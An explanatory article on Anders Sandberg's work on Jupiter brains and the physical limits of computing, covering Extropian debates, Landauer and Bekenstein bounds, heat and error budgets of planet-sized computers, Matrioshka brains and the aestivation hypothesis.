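# Anders Sandberg on Jupiter brains and the physical limits of superintelligence

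## Planet-sized minds and the physics of computing, to 1999

A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer about the size of a planet that hosts one vast mind or many minds. Imagining one is a way to ask how much thinking physics would allow if engineers could arrange a planet's worth of matter however they liked.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, has worked on that question since the late 1990s. He spent years at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and is now at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to IT-säkerhetspodden's *#336* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in September. The abstract of his 1999 paper on Jupiter brains, which the economist Robin Hanson circulated by e-mail in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999), opens with the premise: "Physics limits information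 processing, and hence the possible forms of intelligent beings".

### Where the phrase came from

In August 1999 Anthony Garcia asked the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humans past their biological limits, where the phrase "Jupiter-sized brain" had come from. Garcia remembered seeing it first in messages by Perry Metzger. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, traced it further back to Keith Henson, an American engineer who had talked of converting the mass of Jupiter into computing hardware on which to run versions of himself. Sandberg credited the general idea of planet-sized minds to the British novelist Olaf Stapledon. His account is a participant's recollection, hedged with "I think" and "I guess", rather than a documented etymology. The phrase was already familiar enough that a month earlier Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*,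 had called the Jupiter brain obsolete and proposed a "Matrioshka Brain" in its place.

### A rule for arguing about limits

Two years before that, members of the list had argued over whether physical limits on superintelligence were worth discussing at all. They were debating the "singularity", the supposed point at which minds greater than human make further progress too fast to forecast. Naam (1997), in *Constraints on the "singularity"*, objected that curves of computing power rising to infinity ignored physics, and asked what a plateau would look like under the strictest known constraints. One candidate constraint was the speed of light, which limits how fast a superintelligence can spread and how fast signals can travel inside its "brain".

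Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent theorist of AI risk, answered the same night with what he called a Continuing Challenge (Yudkowsky, 1997). Anyone who wanted to place a physical constraint on superintelligences first had to find one that Yudkowsky himself could not evade. He then offered ways to evade Naam's examples. Sandberg (1997) replied the next day that the exercise was useful only if the evasions relied on the known laws of physics, or on likely extrapolations from them, labelled as such. Otherwise, Yudkowsky could always win by invoking "the pink unicorn force".

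Sandberg then applied the rule to specific claims. Yudkowsky had proposed negative matter, which would let a builder pack any amount of computing material into a given volume at zero net mass. Sandberg answered that negative matter means negative energy, and that if such states existed, the vacuum would decay into them. Yudkowsky had also claimed that the universe has infinite computing power, partly because physical processes use real numbers, which can have endless digits. Sandberg replied that quantum mechanics seems to rule out arbitrary precision. He also addressed the claim that general relativity makes the speed of light arbitrary, so that a superintelligence could fill the universe in no time. He pointed out that the speed of light is constant locally. Some solutions of Einstein's equations do contain shortcuts, but he saw no reason to think that any of these solutions describes our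 universe.

Yudkowsky replied that evening and accepted part of the rule, agreeing not to appeal to the chance that general relativity is wrong. But he put the burden of proof on anyone who asserts a limit, and he asked for a limit that was mathematically unbreakable under known physical law, so a single counterexample within the equations would refute it. He offered Tipler cylinders, rapidly rotating masses around which general relativity permits paths into the past, and concluded that physics permits infinitely fast computers.

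Almost nothing qualifies as a limit under Yudkowsky's standard, because general relativity has solutions for arrangements of matter that nobody expects to find or build, such as Tipler's infinitely long cylinder. Sandberg's standard, unlike Yudkowsky's, yields numbers, though each holds only as long as the physics behind it does. In another message that day, Sandberg complained that every argument he had met against a levelling-off came down to "but maybe SI [superintelligence] will circumvent it". He has kept to his standard since. When Sandberg and Manheim (2021) asked whether value can be infinite, they considered only a single universe that obeys physics as currently understood.

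### Entropy, erasure and heat

Most of the limits in this subject concern entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could have, given what its user can observe and control. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Dividing S by k ln 2 gives the entropy in bits, so a system with 2ⁿ equally likely arrangements has n bits of entropy.

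Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. A memory of n bits has n bits of negentropy if every bit is known to be zero, and none if the bits are random. Negentropy can serve as a kind of fuel. An engine at room temperature could in principle use a blank terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, to turn ambient heat into about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules of work, leaving the memory full of random bits.

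Erasure uses this fuel up. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a known value regardless of what it held before. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum heat this releases in 1961, and his colleague Charles Bennett explains the reasoning in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. Under the laws of motion, two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. But a reset takes two logical states, 0 and 1, to a single one, so the difference between them must pass into parts of the world that carry no data, such as the motion of molecules, whose entropy rises by at least k ln 2. In surroundings at temperature T, this means heat of at least kT ln 2, the Landauer limit. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The limit is proportional to temperature, which is why Sandberg later took an interest in civilizations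 that wait for the universe to cool.

Sandberg's blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation for the computers then in use, nearly nine trillion times the Landauer limit for one bit.

Bennett adds that the effect of resetting a bit depends on whether its value was random. Resetting a random bit only moves its entropy into the surroundings, and the process could in principle run backwards. In ordinary computing the data are not random, since the computer's starting state determines them. Resetting such a bit raises the entropy of the surroundings without lowering entropy anywhere else. Bennett likens this to letting a gas expand without doing any work and then compressing it back to its original volume.

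A programmer can avoid that waste through reversible computing, in which every step can be run backwards. NOT is already reversible because its input can be worked out from its output, but AND is not, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate can compute AND by taking three inputs and flipping the third bit only when the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the result, and applying the gate again undoes the change. Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be made reversible. The machine runs forward while keeping a record of its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs backward, which clears the record without erasing anything. Reversible steps don't have to release any minimum amount of heat. In Bennett's models of machines that drift by thermal motion, the heat released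 per step shrinks towards zero as the machine slows down.

Some philosophers of physics dispute this account. Their test case is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules and so appears to lower entropy without raising it elsewhere. John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle depends on the second law of thermodynamics and so cannot explain why the demon fails to break that law. Bennett concedes that the objection has merit but defends the principle as a guide to which step raises entropy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) places the increase at measurement instead. A machine that must keep measuring and resetting has to produce the entropy at one step or the other, because the second law applies to the whole cycle.

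Error correction is a cycle of this kind, so the Landauer limit applies again. When a stray disturbance flips a bit, nothing in the program determines which bit it will be. The machine has to find the error, and running backward will not clear its record of where the errors were, because that record is random data. Sooner or later it must erase the record or run out of blank memory. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd gives the minimum power the machine must dissipate as εkT ln 2, where ε is the number of bit errors per second and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A reversible computer at 300 K that performs 10³⁰ operations a second and makes one error in every 10¹⁰ must therefore dissipate at least 0.3 watts. An ordinary computer of the same speed that erased one bit per operation would have to dissipate about 3 gigawatts. Reversibility can thus greatly reduce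 the power dissipated, but the size of the reduction depends on the error rate, and Bennett described the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject still in its infancy.

In space, a computer loses heat mainly by radiation. An ideal black surface emits σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. That is about 460 watts at 300 K and sixteen times as much at 600 K. Since the heat per erasure is proportional to T, the maximum rate of erasure per square metre is proportional to T³. At 300 K it is 1.6 × 10²³ erasures a second. A hotter computer can therefore erase faster, but it uses more energy for each erasure.

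### Storage, speed and the ultimate laptop

For storage, Sandberg's favourite limit in 1997 was the bound the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* states that an object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy, in units of k, of at most 2πER/ħc. Here c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E includes the energy of the object's mass. The argument is a thought experiment in which someone lowers the object to the edge of a black hole and lets it fall in with the least possible energy. The object's entropy vanishes from the outside world, while the hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, grows by an amount that depends on E and R. If the object carried more entropy than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics.

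For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Sandberg, who said he always brought the bound up, used it to argue against the idea that technology could grow to infinity in a finite time, because a finite sphere containing finite energy can hold only finite information. The argument also depends on the speed of light, which keeps the sphere from growing infinitely large in that time. Bekenstein claims the bound only for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity, not for large pieces of the universe.

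Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run. Two quantum states can be reliably distinguished only if they are orthogonal, meaning they have zero overlap, so the least time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state is the least time for one step of computing. Earlier physicists had bounded this time by the spread in the system's energy, ΔE, but the spread can be arbitrarily large while the average energy stays fixed, so their bound set no speed limit for a given average energy. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin showed that the time is at least h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy measured from its lowest possible energy.

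Their short proof starts from the overlap between a state and its later self, which is a weighted sum of cosines and sines of Eₙt/ħ, with one pair for each energy Eₙ in the state. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting this inequality into the sum leaves a bound that depends only on the average energy E and the sine part. When the overlap is zero, the sine part is zero too, so t ≥ h/4E. A system that passes through a long series of distinct states can change state only half as fast as one that flips between two, so one joule supports at most 3 × 10³³ operations a second. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) combined the bounds on E and ΔE and showed that the combined bound cannot be tightened.

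Lloyd applied these ideas to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass-energy, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, goes into computing, it performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is the faster, two-state rate; long sequences run at half that speed. To find its memory capacity, Lloyd calculated the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy. Such radiation has a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ K and can register 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, about 75 billion times fewer than Bekenstein's bound allows. Lloyd compares the contents to a thermonuclear explosion. For a computer made of ordinary atoms, storing one bit per nucleus, he calculates about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which may be the more useful figure for imagining a machine.

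Errors are a serious problem even for a one-kilogram computer. Radiating from its whole surface at that temperature, the laptop would give off 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would use up its entire mass-energy in about a fifth of a nanosecond. Even then it could remove only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ faulty bits a second, so it could tolerate at most about one error in every ten billion operations. Lloyd's printed rate per square metre is six times what his formula gives, and his surface area is that of one face of a cube instead of all six, but these mistakes cancel and his totals are right.

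None of this identifies a best size for a mind. The speed limit depends on energy alone, and Lloyd notes that dividing the energy among more processors leaves the total number of operations unchanged. Jupiter's 1.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms would allow about 10⁷⁸ operations a second, whether it formed a single mind or 10²⁷ separate laptops. The Extropians argued over a similar choice when they compared one Jupiter brain with 10³⁰ posthumans of a gram each.

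Size does change how long signals take to travel between parts. A bit in the ultimate laptop flips in about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and light covers only 10⁻¹¹ metres in that time, less than the width of an atom. A signal takes roughly ten billion flips to cross the laptop. Lloyd found that the delay shrinks to about one flip only if the laptop's kilogram of matter collapses into a black hole. Delays are far longer in a planet-sized machine, and whether it could still be one mind depends on how fast its parts work and how much delay between them it can tolerate.

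## Delay, heat, errors and size, from the 1999 paper to later recalculations

The delay a machine can tolerate depends on how far a signal travels while one of its parts takes a single step. Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, a review in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, expressed this as a coherence ratio, S, which is the size of the system divided by the distance a signal travels in one processing step. *Matrioshka Brains*, course notes based on the paper, applies the ratio to the human brain. The brain is about 10 centimetres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a step takes about a millisecond, so a signal crosses the brain in one step and S is 1. A computer chip has a low S and acts as one element. When S is far above 1, the parts have to work without current information about each other.

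A planet-sized machine does badly on this measure. If it is 18,000 kilometres across, sends signals at the speed of light and takes a step every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, S is 6 × 10¹³. To bring S down to 1, the machine would have to slow to about 17 steps a second.

The step of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds is Sandberg's limit for molecular devices, whose chemical bonds would break if they worked much faster. Diamondoid, diamond-like carbon built to an atomic design, could store about 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Matter as dense as a white dwarf star could store 10³⁰, and matter as dense as a neutron star 10⁴⁰. Nuclear reactions would set a shortest step of about 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Light travels less than the width of a proton in that time, so even a speck of nuclear machinery would be highly incoherent and might not compute at all. In a mailing-list message, Sandberg suggested that a lattice of carbon-12 and carbon-13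 nuclei could store data in matter of white-dwarf density, but he saw no obvious way to process data there and thought nuclear matter was even less suitable.

### Zeus, a planet made mostly of wiring

Sandberg's worked design, Zeus, uses molecular matter. *How to Make a Jupiter Brain* (2021), a popular article on the paper, describes a diamondoid sphere 18,000 kilometres in diameter with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. These figures give it the density of solid diamond and less than a hundredth of Jupiter's mass. The carbon would come from the cores of gas giants or from material lifted off a star. A shield around the sphere keeps out radiation and carries radiators, and the fusion reactors that power the machine are outside the shield.

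The processors are quantum dot circuits, which compute with electrons confined in tiny islands of material, and most of them work reversibly. Sandberg put the processors and memory at the surface and ran the connections through the interior, much as the brain's cortex surrounds its white matter. He judged this the best arrangement for saving volume and cooling. The computing layer is 1.35 kilometres thick and takes up about 0.045% of the sphere's volume, while optical links take up over 99.9%.

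They do so even though Sandberg assumed a sparse "small-world" network, in which only 1% of links are long but a message can still get between any two nodes in a few hops. The long links have to cross the sphere, so their length grows with its radius R. If each node needs long links with a total cross-section a, N nodes need a volume of wiring proportional to NaR. The sphere's volume is proportional to R³, so N can grow only as fast as R²/a. Doubling the radius gives eight times the volume but room for only four times as many processors. Spread over the surface, they form a layer of the same thickness as before.

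Thinner links would help, but each link has a limited capacity. The course notes give a quantum limit of 2 × 10¹⁷ bits a second times the square root of the transmitter's power in watts. Sending ten times as much data therefore takes a hundred times the power over one link, but only ten times the power over ten parallel links. Adding links saves energy but takes up room.

Gravity limits the size of a diamondoid brain. The notes give a maximum of about 10,000 kilometres, where the pressure at the centre equals the material's binding energy per unit volume. For a uniform sphere of density ρ and radius R, the central pressure is (2π/3)Gρ²R², where G is the gravitational constant. With diamond's density and its binding energy of about 7.4 electronvolts per atom, the pressure and binding energy per unit volume are equal at a radius of about 11,000 kilometres, so the 10,000-kilometre limit is a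 radius and Zeus is fairly close to it. Zeus's central pressure would be about 1.4 million atmospheres.

### Errors

A planet-sized machine has so many parts that even very rare faults happen constantly. Heat causes some of them. If an energy barrier of height E keeps a bit in its state, thermal motion carries the bit over the barrier with a probability of about exp(−E/kT) per attempt. For a probability of one in 10³⁰, E has to be kT ln(10³⁰), or 69 kT. At 300 K this is 1.8 electronvolts, about half the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. A circuit that lost the barrier energy as heat every time it switched would release a hundred times the Landauer limit. Reversible circuits avoid this by recovering most of that energy.

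*How to Make a Jupiter Brain* cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second. With one error in every 10³⁰ operations, it would still make a trillion errors a second. Reducing that to one error a second takes an energy barrier of 97 kT, or 2.5 electronvolts at room temperature. Thermal errors are fairly easy to suppress at that temperature because the error rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

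Quantum tunnelling sets a second requirement. A particle can pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, with a probability of roughly exp(−2d√(2mE)/ħ), where d is the barrier's width, E its height and m the particle's mass. A barrier of 1.8 electronvolts has to be about 5 nanometres wide to limit an electron to one escape in 10³⁰ attempts. For a carbon atom, 0.03 nanometres is enough. Sandberg's 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre is one bit per cubic nanometre, so at this error rate a memory that dense would have to store its bits in the positions of atoms rather than in trapped electrons.

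Zeus has a shield to protect it from radiation. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays cause errors in today's supercomputers, according to Physics World's *Cosmic challenge: protecting supercomputers from an extraterrestrial threat*. Shielding against them takes care, because water, concrete and other materials containing hydrogen slow fast neutrons to speeds at which they can also upset chips. Some critical systems store two or three copies of each bit so that errors can be detected immediately. The extra copies take up space, and correcting errors requires erasing bits.

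### The heat budget

Sandberg returned to delay and heat in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, leaving quantum limits aside. A signal takes at most 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R, and on average 36R/(35c) to travel between two random points inside it. If the parts take a step every t seconds and must stay synchronized, R must be less than ct/2, or half that if they also need a reply. Without replies, nanosecond steps limit the radius to 15 centimetres, and a sphere with a radius of 6,000 kilometres is limited to 25 steps a second.

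A larger machine can still work as a hierarchy in which small, fast units form larger, slower ones. Sandberg used this idea to argue against the claim that very fast minds would lose interest in an outside world that seemed frozen to them. He wrote that individual members of a civilization of such minds might see the world as frozen, but the civilization as a whole would find the universe moving at a convenient speed.

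Heat is harder to work around. A sphere that produces P watts in every cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T has to satisfy (4/3)πR³P = 4πR²σT⁴, which gives a maximum radius of R = 3σT⁴/P. The table applies Sandberg's formula at 3,600 K, which he took to be the highest temperature that molecular matter survives. Its first row uses a power density from Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. Bradbury (1999) quoted that figure in *Reversible computing & MBrains* to show that nobody could cool a cubic metre of such machinery.

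| Kind of computer | Heat, W per m³ | Maximum radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|
| Nanomechanical logic at 1 GHz | 10¹² | 0.03 mm |
| Chip-like density | 10⁸ | 29 cm |
| Quantum dots, full speed | 62,000 | 470 m |
| Human brain | 14,300 | 2 km |
| Quantum dots, 3% speed | 62 | 470 km |
| Sphere the size of Zeus | 3.2 | 9,000 km |

The fifth row shows the effect of running slowly. In a reversible circuit, the energy lost per step falls in proportion to the speed, so the power falls with the square of the speed. At about 3% of full speed, quantum dots give off a thousandth of the heat, and the sphere can be a thousand times as wide. It then has a billion times the volume and performs about 30 million times as many operations a second. But it is less unified, because the largest part that can stay in step grows only about 32-fold in radius, so the number of such parts rises about 32,000-fold.

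The gain comes entirely from building a bigger machine. The same mass divided into a billion separate 470-metre spheres, far enough apart not to heat one another, could run at full speed and do about 30 times as much computing as the single slow sphere, but would use a thousand times the power. One large slow body makes sense only if energy is scarcer than matter or if the parts need to be close together.

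Zeus would have to run even more slowly at room temperature. If it radiated at 300 K from an area equal to its own surface, and processors filled its whole computing layer, each cubic metre of that layer could give off only about a third of a watt, so the quantum dots would have to run at about 1/430 of full speed.

### Hot or cold

Sandberg found that the total computing rate of a passively radiating computer grows as the twelfth power of its temperature, because a hotter sphere can be much larger. If each cubic metre performs C computations per second and produces P watts of heat, the total rate is 36πσ³T¹²C/P³. Sandberg's post gives 108π instead of 36π, which is three times too high, but the power of T is right.

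Sandberg's erasure rates for a planet-sized system also need correcting. He divided an assumed 1 to 10 watts per cubic metre by the Landauer limit, but he seems to have calculated that limit with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which made his rates 2.3 times too high. The correct limits are 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.9 × 10²⁰ erasures per cubic metre per second at 3,600 K, and 3.5 × 10²² to 3.5 × 10²³ at 3 K.

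The cold machine looks 1,200 times better in these figures only because they assume both machines use the same power. A sphere of 6,000 kilometres at 3,600 K can radiate 4.8 watts per cubic metre of its volume. At 3 K it can radiate about 2 × 10⁻¹² watts per cubic metre, and it would absorb two thirds of that back from the background radiation of space. Ignoring the background, the hot sphere can erase 1.4 × 10²⁰ bits per cubic metre per second and the cold one 8 × 10¹⁰. The erasure rate of a body of fixed size grows as T³, so a hotter machine is faster. But a civilization with a fixed store of energy and no hurry gets more erasures from that energy in the cold.

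Allowing for errors lowers the best temperature. Holding errors to one in 10³⁰ takes an energy barrier of 69 kT, which at 3,600 K would be 21 electronvolts, about six times the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. A barrier only as strong as that bond would fail about once in 100,000 attempts at 3,600 K, and would meet the one in 10³⁰ target only up to about 600 K. A diamondoid computer near its melting point would therefore have to use much of its enormous erasure budget to correct errors.

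### Pumping the heat out

Pumped coolant can carry heat from the interior to radiators much larger than the machine's surface. Sandberg modelled the space the pipes take up. If each cubic metre of computing material produces P watts of heat and each square metre of pipe cross-section carries X watts, the volume V of computing material inside radius R follows dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X. The first term is the area of each new layer, and the second is the area taken up by pipes carrying heat from below. For large R the solution approaches 4πR²X/P, so the computing volume grows only in proportion to the surface area, as it does when wiring is the constraint.

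Sandberg worked an example with quantum dots at full speed, X = 100,000 and a "one km system", and got 7.7 million cubic metres of computing material, about 0.1% of the total. If one kilometre is the radius, his formula gives 20 million cubic metres, or 0.5%. The same radius does reproduce his figure for the next case, in which the circuits run at 3% speed and computing material fills 86% of the sphere.

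The full-speed version of this machine must still radiate about 1.3 × 10¹² watts of heat. At 300 K, that takes a flat square panel 37 kilometres wide that radiates from both faces. In reply to a reader, Sandberg suggested shading such radiators with a big reflector, so that they faced only starlight and the background radiation.

He concluded that asteroid-sized computers are far easier to build than Jupiter-sized ones, and that any planet-sized system would have to be either reversible or "mostly passive storage rather than processing". Stored data that isn't being changed needs power only for fixing errors, so a planet-sized data store is much more plausible than a planet-sized processor.

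The first option, reversible computing, depends on hardware that has been slow to develop. In December 1999 Bradbury believed that groups at MIT and in San Diego were working on reversible versions of CMOS, the standard technology for chips. He also wrote that reversible circuits are bigger and have longer internal delays, because they need extra logic to save the information that ordinary circuits discard, and that they need time to undo their calculations. More than twenty years later, the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues still treated practical reversible computing as yet to be developed, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021).

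Bradbury was answering Wei Dai, another member of the list, who had proposed a cold, reversible core that never erases anything and instead sends its unwanted bits to erasure sites at the edge of the civilization or around black holes. Bradbury found the black holes "very interesting" but doubted the cold core. Cooling anything below 2.7 K takes a great deal of energy, and even at 50 to 100 K the radiators would be so large that they would push the computers apart and lengthen the delays between them.

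### Spreading the machine around a star

Bradbury's own solution was to abandon the single planet-sized body. He had argued that July that a body the size of Jupiter cannot use all of a star's power without melting, and he was right by a wide margin. If Jupiter had to radiate the Sun's whole output, its surface would reach about 18,000 K, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. At 3,600 K it could radiate only about 0.15% of that output. The objection does not apply to Zeus, which runs on its own reactors and doesn't need a star's full power. But it rules out a planet-sized body for anyone who wants as much computing as a star can support.

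Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, named after the nested Russian dolls, surrounds a star with shells of computers. The innermost shell runs hottest, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Builders would choose materials for each shell to suit its temperature. Bradbury expected the shells together to use 80 to 90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell.

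Sandberg told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that if too much of a planet-sized computer's mass is in one place, "it could implode under its own weight", because molecular bonds can bear only a limited load. The magazine itself recommends a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate nodes around a star. It cites a 2013 study in which Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued that self-replicating robots could take Mercury apart within decades and turn it into solar collectors, which could double as computers.

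Laughlin and Adams's team considered a computer that a dying star would largely produce itself. Late in life, stars like the Sun swell and shed a wind of gas and dust. In the team's design, grains of graphite and silicate in the wind become tiny computers that communicate by radio and are powered by the star. According to Centauri Dreams, the best version would measure about 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, run at 150 to 200 K and have roughly the mass of the Earth. Its maximum rate would be 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The wind keeps carrying the machine away, so it would need rebuilding about every 300 years, in a phase of the star's life that lasts about 10,000 years. If 220 is the radius, a signal would take two and a half days to cross the cloud, a delay that makes the machine far better suited to a vast number of separate tasks than to one continuous line of reasoning.

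Bradbury's nested shells do less well under a stricter analysis. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how much computing a shell can do if each operation produces the least possible entropy. For a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T*, a shell at temperature T can perform (4L/3k ln 2)(1/T − 1/T*) operations a second. The factor of 4/3 arises because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than its energy divided by its temperature.

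If a hotter shell at T₁ sits inside a cooler one at T₂, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer one 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same as the outer shell would contribute alone. The inner shell only does some of the computing earlier, and it lowers the total if the engines that power the computers fall short of ideal efficiency. Wright notes that reversible computing might avoid the energy use per operation, but not the energy lost to errors.

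Nesting does help when computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires, as present ones do, and when how much they compute depends on the power they receive rather than their temperature. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could together use 3.6 times the star's output, because each reuses the energy that the previous one gave off. The advantage of Bradbury's design therefore disappears as computers approach the Landauer limit.

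Wright also finds that making a shell larger adds little computing power. A larger shell is cooler and gets more operations from the same light, but its computing rate grows only as the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20%. Builders with too little material to enclose the star do best to place it as close to the star as it can survive, because the stronger light there more than makes up for the extra energy each operation needs.

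## The aestivation hypothesis, 2016–2017

The background radiation cools as space expands, so computers will have their coldest surroundings far in the future. A civilization that cares about how much it computes in total, rather than when, therefore has a reason to save its energy until then. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed this as an answer to the Fermi question of where intelligent aliens are, if they exist. Armstrong and Sandberg had calculated in 2013 that a civilization could use the resources of one solar system to send colonizing machines to nearly every other system in a large part of the visible universe. A civilization with a billion-year head start should have arrived long ago, yet astronomers see no trace of one.

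In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that such civilizations did expand and are now dormant. To aestivate is to sleep through the hot season, as some animals do. Oxford's record places the paper in the November 2016 issue of the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society. The preprint is dated 10 May 2017, and the authors still called the paper "in press" after posting it.

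### Dyson's hibernation

The physicist Freeman Dyson had already proposed sleeping as a way to stretch a finite supply of energy. In *Time Without End* (1979), he asked whether life could last forever in a universe that never stops expanding. He assumed that if a creature were rebuilt to work at a lower temperature θ, its subjective time would pass at a rate proportional to θ. It would use energy at a rate proportional to θ², because it would produce entropy more slowly and each unit of entropy takes less energy to produce in the cold. Cooling down would therefore reduce the energy it needs for each unit of subjective time.

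The creature also has to lose its heat. Dyson showed that the maximum rate at which a body with a fixed number of electrons can radiate heat is proportional to θ³. This falls faster than the rate at which the creature produces heat, so below a certain temperature it can't radiate heat fast enough. His solution was for the creature to hibernate, staying awake for only a fraction g of the time but radiating all the time. If g and θ both fall as t^(−α), the total subjective time is the integral of t^(−2α), which is infinite when α is at most 1/2. The energy used is the integral of t^(−3α), which is finite when α is above 1/3. With α = 3/8, Dyson found that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in a few hours.

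Krauss and Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that Dyson's scheme fails if the expansion of the universe is accelerating, as observations by then suggested. An accelerating universe has a lowest temperature, and life that cannot keep cooling gets only a finite subjective time from finite energy. They also argued that hibernation fails in any expanding universe. Hibernating life needs an alarm clock, which uses power and must eventually break, and a civilization with finite memory must keep erasing old data to make room for new. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme does not work under continued acceleration, but maintained that its central idea still holds if analog computers replace digital ones.

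Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had a more modest aim. The civilizations in their hypothesis take one long sleep and then do an enormous but finite amount of computing.

### The 10³⁰ multiplier

At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough for 1/(kT ln 2) bit erasures, or 3.9 × 10²² at today's background temperature of 2.7 K. When dark energy dominates, space grows exponentially and the background temperature falls as T = T₀e^(−Ht), where H is the expansion rate. With the paper's value of H, the temperature halves about every ten billion years, and each halving doubles the number of erasures per joule.

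The cooling stops because a universe that expands this way has a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach the observer. Theory predicts that the horizon emits faint radiation at the de Sitter temperature of ħH/2πk, or 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, a joule is enough to erase 3.9 × 10⁵² bits, which is 10³⁰ times as many as today.

Sandberg and his co-authors estimate that the background will reach this floor in about 1.4 × 10¹² years. Their printed formula multiplies by H where it should divide, and the corrected version gives about 1.0 × 10¹² years. The shorter time also fits their statement that the background will reach 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years.

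They argue that refrigeration can't replace waiting, because even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder computer saves. Very large black holes are already colder than the background, and one of a billion solar masses will remain so for about 520 billion years. But such a black hole would absorb little heat, less than a watt from surroundings at a few millionths of a kelvin.

Even a reversible computer must spend energy erasing bits, because it has to correct errors and needs blank memory. Cooling makes thermal errors rarer, but below about 10⁻⁸ K tunnelling limits storage instead, and further cooling no longer helps with errors. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that the sleepers could also sensibly wake when the temperature reaches 10⁻⁸ K. Once the temperature reaches its floor, waiting longer gains them nothing, while their hardware and data keep decaying. Without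 a floor, waiting a little longer would always be better and nobody would ever compute anything, a problem Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

Starting to compute now and continuing through the cold era would reduce the total computation a civilization could do, even though the wait is short compared with its life. Each joule used today allows exponentially fewer bit erasures than the same joule used later.

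All of this assumes that dark energy stays constant, which is less certain than it was in 2017. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports evidence from exploding stars that dark energy changes over time, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory. Fading dark energy would lower the temperature floor but also slow the cooling. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse. The background would then warm up again, and a civilization that slept too long would miss the low temperatures it had waited for.

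### A civilization the size of a supercluster

The multiplier of 10³⁰ applies only if the computer itself stays as cold as the background, and any computer that uses power warms itself. The authors' example is a civilization that fills a sphere 50 megaparsecs in radius, about the size of a supercluster of galaxies. (A megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years.) If it radiates from its whole surface like an ideal black body, its temperature is

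T = (P/4πσr² + T_dS⁴)^(1/4),

where P is its power, r its radius and T_dS the de Sitter temperature. A total power of one watt, spread over this immense volume, keeps it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K. It can then make 3.8 × 10³³ erasures a second, but it is ten billion billion times hotter than the floor.

While self-heating dominates, T grows as P^(1/4), so the rate of erasure, P/(kT ln 2), grows as P^(3/4). But a store of energy E lasts only for a time E/P, and the total number of erasures it allows, E/(kT ln 2), falls as P^(−1/4). A civilization that can wait therefore gets the most erasures from its energy by running as slowly as it can. Cutting the power by a factor of 10,000, for example, makes the energy last 10,000 times as long and allows ten times as many erasures.

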